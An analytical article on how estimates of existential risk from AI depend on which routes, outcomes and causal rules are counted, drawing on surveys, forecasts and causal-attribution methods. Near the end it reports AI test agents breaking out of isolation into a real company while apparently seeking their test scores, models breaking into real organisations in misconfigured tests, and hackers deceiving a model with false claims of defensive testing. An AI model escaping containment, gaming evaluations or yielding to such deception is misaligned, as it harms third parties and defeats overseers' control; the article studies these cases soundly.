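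A forum writer's estimates give an even larger ratio. The writer put direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, after allowing for safety measures, and "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy at roughly 40%. The writer expected people to love AI and perhaps accept being happy and powerless in exchange for speed, as some junior programmers have begun to do with coding assistants. If the two estimates don't overlap, they total 50%, five times the takeover figure. But a country can lose its democracy and win it back, so some of the 40% may not be existential catastrophe.

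| Forecaster | Takeover or loss of control | Added for other routes | Total | Total divided by takeover | Change in the outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 9% mass death, 15% other irreversible failures | 46% | 2.1 | Yes, mainly in the last 15% |
| Commenter on Christiano's list | 24% | About 7% misuse | 31% | 1.3 | None evident |
| Critch | 35% | 50% industrial dehumanization | 85% | 2.4 | None, all extinction |
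| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | 2.6% | About 8% | About 10.6%, if no overlap | About 4 | None, though only the 8% is limited to the near future |
| Forum writer | About 10% | About 40% | About 50%, if no overlap | About 5 | Yes, includes loss of democracy |

People with the lowest takeover figures have the largest ratios. Critch added 50 points and Bentham's Bulldog only 8, but Bentham's Bulldog has the higher ratio because 8 points is large relative to a takeover figure of 2.6%. Doubling a narrow figure such as Carlsmith's would therefore be the wrong way to estimate his figure for all routes. Someone may trust engineers to align AI and still expect dictators to use it, or may think doom from misaligned AI so likely that little probability remains for other routes.

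Changing the outcome and deadline can move a figure more than changing which routes count. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter who thought these figures were too close together gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a sixfold difference even though neither figure excludes any route. The commenter's figure for doom is five times Buterin's, though their figures for extinction by 2050 are close.

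More splits may follow. *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tool that lets people break down their P(doom) by threat, see how sensitive it is to their assumptions, and compare it with other people's. For now, the published splits come from a handful of people, most of whom think routes other than takeover are important. Someone who thinks only takeover matters has little reason to publish a split.

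### A survey of 75 researchers

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other scenario, had caused it.

Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence once those systems are capable enough. In the third, which is milder, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios are a war that AI makes worse, counted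 only if there would have been no catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the scenarios are meant to cover every possibility. This can happen even if each person's answers add up to 100%, because a median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority favours a scenario. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. In this survey, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

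For the same reason, adding the medians of the three takeover scenarios (a sum between 30% and 37.5%) does not give the weight of takeover as a whole. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett first added up each person's three answers and then took the median of the totals, which was 50%. So the typical respondent thought that if AI causes an existential catastrophe, there is an even chance that it will happen through one of these three forms of takeover.

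This result implies that the median ratio of total risk to takeover risk is 2. Someone who assigns half of the risk to takeover has a total of twice their takeover figure, and because a smaller share always means a larger ratio, the respondent with the median share also has the median ratio. That ratio is close to Christiano's 2.1 and Critch's 2.4, and it comes from a much larger group. It may be a little too high, because some of the scenarios that respondents had in mind under "other" could also be takeovers.

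The same researchers gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, but their median for takeover isn't necessarily half of that, 5%. Suppose three researchers put the total risk at 1%, 10% and 60%, and takeover's share of it at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 10% and 50%, and their product is 5%. But the researchers' own figures for takeover are 0.5%, 2% and 54%, with a median of 2%. The results differ because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. If the researchers most worried about AI are also the most worried about takeover, the product of the medians can be far from any researcher's own figure.

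Respondents also disagreed a great deal, which the typical ratio of 2 doesn't show. A respondent who gave 70% to war or misuse can have assigned at most 30% to takeover, so their ratio is above 3, while one who gave 70% to a hostile superintelligence has a ratio below 1.5. Most respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"). Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked them not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

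Of the respondents, 69% said they now thought the classic story of a single hostile superintelligence less likely than they did when they entered the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that this need not mean respondents found the story less plausible in itself, since they may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

When the survey question covered only the next 50 years, the median for all routes fell from 10% to 5%, and the mean from 23% to 12%. For these researchers, that limit made about as much difference as counting only takeover.

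### A narrow question with a higher answer

In 2021, a survey about misaligned AI alone produced higher numbers than a survey about every kind of AI catastrophe, though its numbers should be lower if takeover is only about half of the risk. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, sent the two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

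Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's question included misuse and war, and the answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. One of the people who ran the survey remarked that its answers should, if anything, have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey. The high results of Bensinger's survey puzzled Michael Aird, who discussed several explanations with Bensinger and others.

**Who replied.** MIRI has long been known for its pessimism, and its staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. The five gave a mean of 80%. When Bensinger excluded them and the 17 people who had named no employer, the mean fell from 40% to 28%, not far above the earlier survey's 23%, but the median only fell from 30% to 26%.

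So a few very pessimistic people explain much of the difference between the means but little of the difference between the medians. The rest of the sample also differed, because the earlier survey went to more groups whose main subject isn't advanced AI and to no OpenAI staff. In Bensinger's survey, respondents who named OpenAI as their employer gave a median of 26%. If they had also taken the earlier survey and answered the same way, they would have raised its median.

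**The answer scale.** Bensinger let people write down any number. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that such a list makes low answers seem more normal. People still chose high answers. Their respondents had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, so the more worried half must have averaged about 36% or more. But the list could have nudged undecided people towards a lower number, and small changes in the answers near the middle are enough to move a median.

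Bensinger's question specified the route but worded the outcome loosely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, which is supposed to mean much the same. But one respondent pointed out that this could also describe a future far better than the present that might have been better still. The respondent tried to compromise between the two readings and answered 20%.

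Other respondents' comments show how broadly they interpreted the question. One answered 50% but noted that this included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since humanity might need such AI to reach the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, this person would have answered about 15%. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the question literally. A third counted the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for AI to satisfy in any lasting way. These are strange things to include in a figure for misaligned takeover, and each makes the figure larger.

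In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said that losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that Ord uses the term only when most of humanity's potential is lost. Bensinger had left the threshold out of the survey because he thought a catastrophe from AGI would nearly always destroy almost everything, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. That may be true of the futures that worried him most, but some of his respondents had counted mild disappointments, for which the threshold does matter.

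He also acknowledged that people who knew his views or had followed an earlier forum debate may have adjusted their answers towards his. One summary of the results called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust". A commenter suggested that some people might have misread the question, assuming that AI fails to do what its deployers intend and estimating only how bad the result would be. That would explain a few of the highest answers. But someone replied that they knew at least one person who did put the risk that high, and expected that the people who gave those answers meant them.

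Misaligned AI cannot be more dangerous than all AI dangers together. The pessimists from MIRI and the loose description of the outcome probably did most to raise Bensinger's results, though nobody can say how much each contributed without putting both questions to the same people. A three-to-one gap in the wrong direction shows that differences between surveys can easily hide the effect of adding routes. The splits by individual forecasters and the shares in the 2020 survey are better evidence of that effect.

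### "Human inability to control"

A larger series of surveys allows a cleaner test of the wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so the groups that saw different versions should have similar opinions. They also used the same kind of answer box, so any large difference between their answers comes from the question.

The 2023 survey in this series had 2,778 respondents, about half of whom estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for this question. The question doesn't specify a route, so it should cover misuse and war as well as takeover. Another version asked only about outcomes caused by human inability to control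 advanced AI systems, and a third asked about future AI advances in general but only within the next 100 years.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the survey, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. If 51% of people answer 10% or more, the median must be at least 10%. The general question had a median of 5%, so the 51% must come from another version. It most likely comes from the version about control, because a time limit should only lower the answer. If so, the narrower question again got the higher answer, with a median at least twice that of the broader one.

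One person couldn't consistently hold both opinions, because every catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. People often judge a specific story more probable than a general statement that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A researcher who reads only of "AI advances" may not think of a specific way they could kill everyone, while the phrase "inability to control" describes one. Some researchers may also have assumed the loss of control and estimated only the chance that catastrophe would follow, a misreading that may also have raised a few of the answers to Bensinger's survey.

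The doubling makes the change look larger than it is. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them choose the next round number up. Here 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead.

The next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, shows little sign of a reversal. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. The mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%. Together, the other two versions must therefore have averaged almost the same as the general one. If the researchers who read about a loss of control gave higher answers on average, those who read the remaining version gave answers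 low enough to offset them.

By then the median for the general question had doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10%, although the question covered no additional routes. The sample had changed too. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the question sets no date, so nobody can convert the 10% into a risk per year or compare it directly with a forecast for 2050 or 2100.

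A figure can depend far more on who answers than on which routes the question covers. When the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same general question, the mean was 50.5% and the median fell between 40% and 60%. The mean was three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, and the median was about ten times theirs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons: the attendees were self-selected, two years of rapid progress had passed, the audience chose from ranges of percentages, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

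Researchers' answers to the same survey differ by much more than counting extra routes would change a figure. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. If a researcher who answered 1% doubled that figure to include routes they had left out, it would still be less than a tenth of 25%.

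## When is a catastrophe due to AI if AI was only one of its causes?

According to Axios, a doom figure covers the catastrophes that AI "causes". If a misaligned AI took over the world, most people would agree that AI caused the catastrophe. It is much less clear whether AI caused a nuclear war if it revealed where the submarines were, but generals then panicked and a president ordered the launch. Such a war could have a dozen causes, and AI would be only one of them.

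Anyone who includes war or misuse in a doom figure needs a rule for deciding which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Lawyers, epidemiologists and advertisers face the same problem and have tried several rules. They may count something as a cause if the harm could not have happened without it, if it was the last decisive step, or if it made the harm more likely. They may also divide responsibility among all the causes. The same expectations can lead to very different figures, depending on the rule.

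### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of an existential war over some period depends on whether armed forces use AI decision aids, which recommend actions to commanders, and whether a severe international crisis breaks out.

| | No severe crisis | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision aids | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI decision aids | 0.2% | 8% |

Without a crisis, the decision aids add only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. In a crisis they add 6, perhaps because frightened officials with minutes to decide accept a recommendation to strike first. If there is a crisis and the aids are in use, the risk is 8%. How many of those 8 percentage points should an AI doom figure include?

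### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, AI counts as a cause of the war if the war would not have happened without it. Without the decision aids, the risk falls from 8% to 2%, so AI is necessary for 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the risk. Without the crisis, the risk falls from 8% to 0.2%, so the crisis is necessary for 7.8 points, or 97.5%. The two shares add up to 172.5%.

The two shares add up to more than 100% because most of these wars need both causes and are therefore counted twice. The crisis alone would produce 2 points of risk, and AI alone would produce 0.2. Each figure includes the 0.1 points that would exist without either cause, so at most 2.1 of the 8 points could arise with one or both causes missing. The other 5.9 or more need both.

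The same thing happens with real diseases. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data it uses, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.51% for people with both. By the but-for test, smoking was necessary for 85% of the risk in the last group and asbestos for 79%.

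The overlap matters to a reader who lists an AI figure with figures for nuclear war and pandemics and expects them to add up to the total risk, but not to someone who only wants to know how much safer the world would be without the decision aids.

The answer also depends on what people assume would have been used instead of the AI. In the example, commanders without decision aids go back to human advisers. If they would otherwise have used a more cautious AI that kept the risk in a crisis at 1.5%, choosing the reckless one accounts for 6.5 percentage points.

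The 6-point figure also depends on the decision aids never preventing a war, but they might prevent some by exposing false alarms. In the extreme case, they would prevent every war that the crisis alone would have caused (2 points) and cause new ones (8 points). The risk would still rise from 2% to 8%, but every war that happened would have needed AI. From the two percentages alone, a forecaster can conclude only that AI was necessary for between 6 and 8 points of the risk.

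Without some limit, very remote causes pass the test. A nuclear war, for example, would not have happened without the discovery of fission or the births of the leaders who fought it. Careful users therefore require a "substantial" contribution, but deciding what is substantial takes some of the judgment the test was meant to replace.

### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test gives its strangest results when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a misaligned AI and a terrorist group release different plagues in the same week, and either plague would have killed everyone. If the AI had done nothing, everyone would still have died, so by the but-for test the AI did not cause the extinction. The same reasoning applies to the terrorists, so the test implies that neither of them caused it.

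A common fix is to describe the event more precisely, as this extinction by these two viruses in this week. But if every detail of timing is part of the event, anything that hastened or delayed it by an hour becomes a cause.

More often, one cause would act before another could. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that misaligned AI destroys humanity, and thinks that in half of those cases a nuclear war or an engineered plague would have done so later if AI had not. A strict but-for count attributes only 20% to AI. Most people would say 40%, because AI would be what killed everyone. The gap widens as someone expects more danger from other sources, so a very pessimistic person could honestly report a low but-for figure for AI.

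### Proximate cause

The proximate cause is the last decisive step before the harm. (Courts use the phrase more loosely, for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability.) In the invented example, human leaders gave the order to launch, so neither AI nor the crisis gets any of the 8 points.

This rule gives each catastrophe one cause, so the figures for different causes don't overlap. An investigator can also apply it without guessing what would have happened otherwise. Advertisers have adopted a version of it for the same reasons. Luo and colleagues describe "last-click attribution", which gives full credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Studies have found that earlier advertisements make people more likely to respond to later ones, but the rule gives the earlier ones no credit.

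Applied to a doom figure, the rule would exclude nearly every war that AI helped cause and much AI misuse, since a human usually launches the weapon or releases the pathogen. It could even exclude some takeovers by misaligned AI. If a hostile AI tricked a president into starting a war, the president's order would still be the last decisive step, although Carlsmith's argument covers such a case.

The result can also depend on a detail of military procedure. Suppose an officer approves every launch recommendation from a computer without reading it, and the government then lets the computer launch the missiles itself. The crisis, the bad advice and the number of dead could all stay the same, but all 8 points would now be attributed to AI instead of humans. Putting the officer back would cut the AI doom figure to zero without making anyone safer.

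### Raising the probability

A looser rule counts AI as a cause if it made the catastrophe more likely. Some courts look for an exposure that more than doubled the risk. If it did, and if the exposure never protects anyone, then more than half of the cases would not have happened without it, so it was more likely than not necessary for any one victim's harm.

Courts do not always require that a cause double the risk. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about a person who developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after being exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%, which means there was roughly a 15% chance that it was necessary for the cancer to occur. The court still held the employer fully responsible because the workplace exposure had "materially increased the risk".

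In the invented crisis, AI quadruples the risk, so it passes both tests and all 8 points count, including the 2 that would have been there without AI. Outside a crisis, AI raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. This exact doubling fails a test that requires more than doubling, though it would probably count as a material increase. A small change in an estimate near the threshold could therefore add a class of wars to the doom figure or remove it.

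A standard that counts every contribution as a cause would count almost everything, since a hot summer or a bad harvest can also make war more likely. A rule that counts something as a cause only if it raises the average risk of war can miss the cause of a particular war. Suppose an automated warning system corrects nine false alarms that would have led to war, then raises a tenth that does lead to one. This rule would not count the system as a cause because it lowered the overall risk of war, even though it caused the one war that happened by the but-for test.

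### Dividing the credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide what a group earns among its members, and the same method works for dividing a risk among its causes. Each cause's share is the average risk it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

With two causes there are two orders:

- If AI arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% and gets 0.1 points. The crisis then raises it from 0.2% to 8% and gets 7.8.
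- If the crisis arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.1% to 2% and gets 1.9 points. AI then raises it from 2% to 8% and gets 6.

AI's average contribution is (0.1 + 6) / 2 = 3.05 points, and the crisis's is (7.8 + 1.9) / 2 = 4.85 points. Together they account for the 7.9 points above the baseline. Neither accounts for the 0.1-point baseline itself, which would exist without them.

Luo and colleagues reach the same division by sorting cases. If only one factor mattered in a case, they assign it all the responsibility. If the harm required both factors, or either would have been enough, they assign half to each. If the harm would have happened without either, they assign none to them. For the worker with lung cancer, this method attributes 51.77% to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos, and the remaining 2.66% to other influences such as genes. In the invented example, the same formula attributes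 about 38.1% of the 8% risk to AI, which is again 3.05 points.

This rule handles the two plagues sensibly, since the AI and the terrorists each get half. Nobody can observe how many wars needed both causes and how many would have followed from either one, but the result doesn't depend on those numbers because the rule splits both kinds of war equally between the causes.

An equal split is still a choice, and Luo and colleagues also try three other rules. One treats careless employers as more blameworthy than smokers, one treats smokers as more blameworthy, and one assigns more responsibility to the patient's own vulnerability. With the same medical data, smoking's share ranges from about 33% to about 62%, depending on the rule. They leave users of the method to decide which rule is fair.

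The shares also depend on how many causes are on the list. Suppose that an existential war is impossible without nuclear weapons, and that someone lists these as a third cause. The three causes can be added in six orders. AI adds 6 points in two of them, 0.1 in one, and nothing in the three where it comes before the weapons. Its average falls by about a third, from 3.05 points to about 2.02, although nobody has changed their mind about what AI does.

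| Rule | Points for AI | Points for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, if AI never prevents a war | 6 | 7.8 |
| Proximate cause | 0 | 0 |
| Raising the probability | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley division between two causes | 3.05 | 4.85 |

The Shapley division is useful for sharing out blame or making a list of risks add up, but it is a poor guide to how much removing a cause would reduce the risk. A government that banned the decision aids would cut the risk in a crisis by 6 points, about twice the share assigned to AI.

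### Catastrophes that AI could have prevented

All four rules so far deal with AI that exists and does something. In their 2020 survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defined an existential catastrophe due to AI more broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided if its "development, deployment or governance of AI" had been different. This covered catastrophes that AI causes directly, as well as those in which it is a significant risk factor and which would not have happened without it. It also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

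A commenter noticed that the definition seemed to include even some catastrophes that happen in a world without AGI. Suppose nobody has developed AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, then humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently, so the definition would count the catastrophe as due to AI.

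The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The organisers guessed that most respondents hadn't considered the question and that the ambiguity probably had little effect on the results, but they couldn't be certain. The war of 2050 did not fit the survey's war scenario, so a respondent who counted it would have had to put it under "other".

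Another commenter called combining catastrophes from too much AI and from too little in one number a really bad conflation. The organisers answered that humanity could have avoided both kinds by making different decisions about AI. That is true, but the decisions would be opposite. Two people could give the same percentage even though one might want to slow AI development for fear of a takeover and the other might want to speed it up for fear of the war of 2050.

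If an AI doom figure includes disasters that aligned AI could have prevented, it has no natural limit. It would include an asteroid strike or a natural plague if a sufficiently capable aligned AI could have deflected the asteroid or cured the plague. The more someone expects of aligned AI, the closer their figure would come to the total risk from every source. Still, a government that delays a protective technology may cause deaths just as surely as one that permits a dangerous technology, and anyone deciding how fast to develop AI should consider both.

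Requiring that AI actually took part would exclude the asteroid and the war of 2050, but not every case in which AI failed to act. Suppose health agencies dismiss the people who watch for new diseases and rely on an AI system, which then misses an outbreak. The system did nothing, but it had replaced people who might have raised the alarm. If they would have done so in time, the switch to AI passes the but-for test.

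### What forecasting questions mean by "cause"

People who write forecasting questions have to decide these matters in advance, because someone will eventually have to judge the answer. On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, a question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". A global catastrophe here means that the human population falls by at least a tenth within five years. In June 2026, the question's 468 forecasters put this conditional chance at 25%.

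This figure is a share of future catastrophes, so it isn't a doom figure by itself. Multiplying it by the chance of a global catastrophe gives the probability of one due to AI. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* multiplied the share at the time, 40%, by a 33% chance of a catastrophe this century to get about 13%. The forecasters disagreed widely about the share, with the middle half of their answers running from 15% to 75%.

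The same post quotes the question's rule that a catastrophe is due to AI only if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". "Principally" implies that a catastrophe with several causes should be attributed to the largest one, but the rule doesn't explain how to compare them. In the invented example, the crisis is a larger cause than AI under both the but-for test and the Shapley division, so a judge who used either would attribute none of the wars to AI.

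The question's title and definition also differ in what they cover. "Failure-mode" in the title would exclude a catastrophe caused by a terrorist whose AI worked perfectly, but "deployment" in the definition could include it.

The forecasts in the series are easiest to combine if each catastrophe has one cause. Tamay makes that assumption in *A Global Catastrophe This Century* when adding up the probabilities for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, but notes that a nuclear war might make biological warfare more likely. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) gives AI a 3.06% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and biotechnology 2.21%, and also warns that some catastrophes could make others worse. As with Ord's list, a plague designed with AI could be counted in either category.

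A newer Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), deals with mixed causes more explicitly. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, its fine print counts events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. In October 2025, the forecast stood at 2%, from 76 forecasters.

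This wording includes misuse and AI-fuelled war, and excludes the war of 2050 that an AGI might have prevented. Oddly, though, the one-year limit also excludes deaths from a pathogen that an army designs with AI, stores for three years and then releases in a war without further help from AI.

How a judge interprets "extremely unlikely" can also make a large difference. In the invented example, the crisis alone carries a 2% risk of war. If the judge regards 2% as extremely unlikely, every war that happens in a crisis with AI counts, so all 8 points are included. Otherwise, the judge has to work out whether this particular war would have happened without AI.

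The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the superforecasters' 0.38%, asked for the probability that AI "will cause" human extinction. That wording leaves unclear whether cases with several causes count. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later posted follow-up questions to the newer Metaculus question, so it probably meant something close to the but-for rule.

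The tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) also collected estimates for nuclear war and biological pathogens. These risks can overlap with AI risk. One team discussed how armed forces might use AI in strategic planning without understanding it and end up in a nuclear war as a result. A forecaster could reasonably have counted that war under nuclear weapons, AI, or both.

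When the organisers later asked about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, they dropped the causal condition, perhaps unintentionally. They reported the answers as extinction risk from AI, but extinction caused by an asteroid impact in 2090 would also have counted. The omission probably explains little of the increase in the superforecasters' estimates, because the same group thought extinction from other causes much less likely than extinction from AI.

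Forecasting questions about smaller AI disasters use various other rules. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares several from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet with play money. Two Metaculus questions count a disaster only if an AI system behaved unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. A Manifold question about $1 billion of damage requires the AI to take part in the decisions that lead to the disaster, so helping someone develop a weapon is not enough. Another, about a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, includes AI misuse and the use of AI in conflict.

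The broadest of these rules seems to have raised the forecast. The question about a million deaths got a probability of 32%, higher than a question about 100,000 deaths that excluded any AI acting on the orders of an authorised human. The post gives the broader rule as a likely reason, but it can't be the only one, because the million-death question also accepted economic damage instead of deaths and had a slightly later deadline.

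| Question | AI's required part | War that humans start on an AI's advice | Plague that terrorists design with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI "failure-mode" | Principal cause, through its deployment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Metaculus, population below 5,000 | Substantial and necessary, within the year before | Counts if the war was extremely unlikely without the advice | Counts if AI's help was necessary and recent |
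| Metaculus, AI malfunction | Unexpected behavior, with no human orders or negligence | Counts only if the advice was a malfunction and nobody was negligent | Does not count |
| Manifold, $1 billion of damage | Part in the decisions | Probably counts | Does not count if AI only helped with the design |
| Manifold, a million deaths or $100 billion | Damage directly attributable to AI, including misuse | Probably counts | Probably counts |

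The Forecasting Research Institute drafted another rule for a question about AI accidents before 2050. It excludes an accident if later analysis can attribute it entirely to human error or malice. This rule comes closest to a clear instruction for mixed cases, because partial human blame does not exclude an accident.

### Three incidents from 2025 and 2026

Recent break-ins by AI systems were far too small to count as catastrophes, but they raise the same classification problem. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were state-sponsored had used its Claude model for espionage. They gave Claude small tasks and falsely told it that it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company.

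Most people would call this misuse, since the hackers chose the targets and intended the harm. Someone interested in safeguards could call it human error, because Anthropic had released a system that strangers could deceive in this way. It could also be called a failure of alignment, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and Claude did it. All three descriptions can be true at once. The campaign would not have happened in the same way if the hackers, the weak safeguards or the model's compliance had been absent, so each was a cause by the but-for test.

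In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI had not asked them to attack a real company, so the break-in looks much more like misalignment than the espionage did.

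Yet people had chosen to run a hacking test with capable agents, and the barriers around it failed. An investigator who started from the barriers could describe the whole event as a security lapse at OpenAI. Under the Metaculus questions about malfunctions, the agents' unexpected behavior points to yes, but the answer would be no if the judge attributed the breach to negligent monitoring.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed other cases, in which several of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. "Misconfigured test" is an accurate description, because with the right settings the models could not have reached those organisations. But the models may also have had signs that their targets were real, and a better-aligned model might have noticed them and stopped. If so, the wrong settings and the models' behavior were both necessary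 for the break-ins, like the crisis and the decision aids in the invented example.

The company that built the system often publishes the first account of such an incident, and it has an interest in which cause is listed first. Engineers can correct a faulty setting quickly, while a model that keeps attacking after it has left the test may need retraining. A forecaster who classifies past incidents by the labels in company reports could count many human errors and few signs of misalignment, even if nearly every case involved both.

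## How can AI's share of the risk of a pandemic or a war be estimated?

A forecaster can apply the but-for test to a future catastrophe. They estimate its probability with and without a certain AI capability, then take the difference.

The method suits cases in which AI makes some other danger worse. In these cases AI is what Toby Ord calls a risk factor, something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, without itself being the catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the fighting, but the governments involved could use their nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

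Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI could be a risk factor even if nobody builds AGI. For example, social media algorithms can spread false claims about vaccines, and fewer people would accept vaccination or quarantine in a deadly pandemic as a result. Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear states, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and tempt some governments to develop biological weapons. It could also make a takeover more likely if developers skip safety work to stay ahead.

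They presented this as a hypothesis and drew a diagram of the causal chains, but did not estimate how strong any of the links are. Some would be very hard to estimate. People spread rumours about vaccines long before social media existed, so a forecaster would have to guess how many people would have refused a vaccine anyway.

### Forecasts of epidemics

The method is easier to apply to a narrower question. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

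The participants then considered thirteen capabilities that language models might gain. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert estimated that if a model did this by early 2026, the risk of an epidemic would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

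The 0.3% forecast already allows for some chance that AI gains the capability, so subtracting it from 1.5% understates AI's contribution, at 1.2 percentage points. If an expert put that chance at 10%, it would account for 0.15 points (10% of 1.5%), or half of the baseline. The risk without the capability would then be about 0.17%, and AI would add about 1.33 points. The correction would be smaller for most participants, because they expected such capabilities to arrive only between 2030 and 2040.

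The answer to a hypothetical question can also reflect more than the effect of the capability it describes. An expert who imagines a model matching top virologists in early 2026 is also imagining that AI has advanced faster than expected, and may raise the forecast partly because of other things such a model could do. Stopping the model from answering virology questions would not remove that part of the risk.

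The condition was met almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, their forecast for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%.

People may not adopt the forecast they gave for a hypothetical once it has come true. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people after the o3 result, and the median was still 0.3%. However, this was a different group, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

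The 2025 study also asked about safeguards. When asked to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies made it hard to trick their models into giving dangerous help and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these forecasts, the two measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

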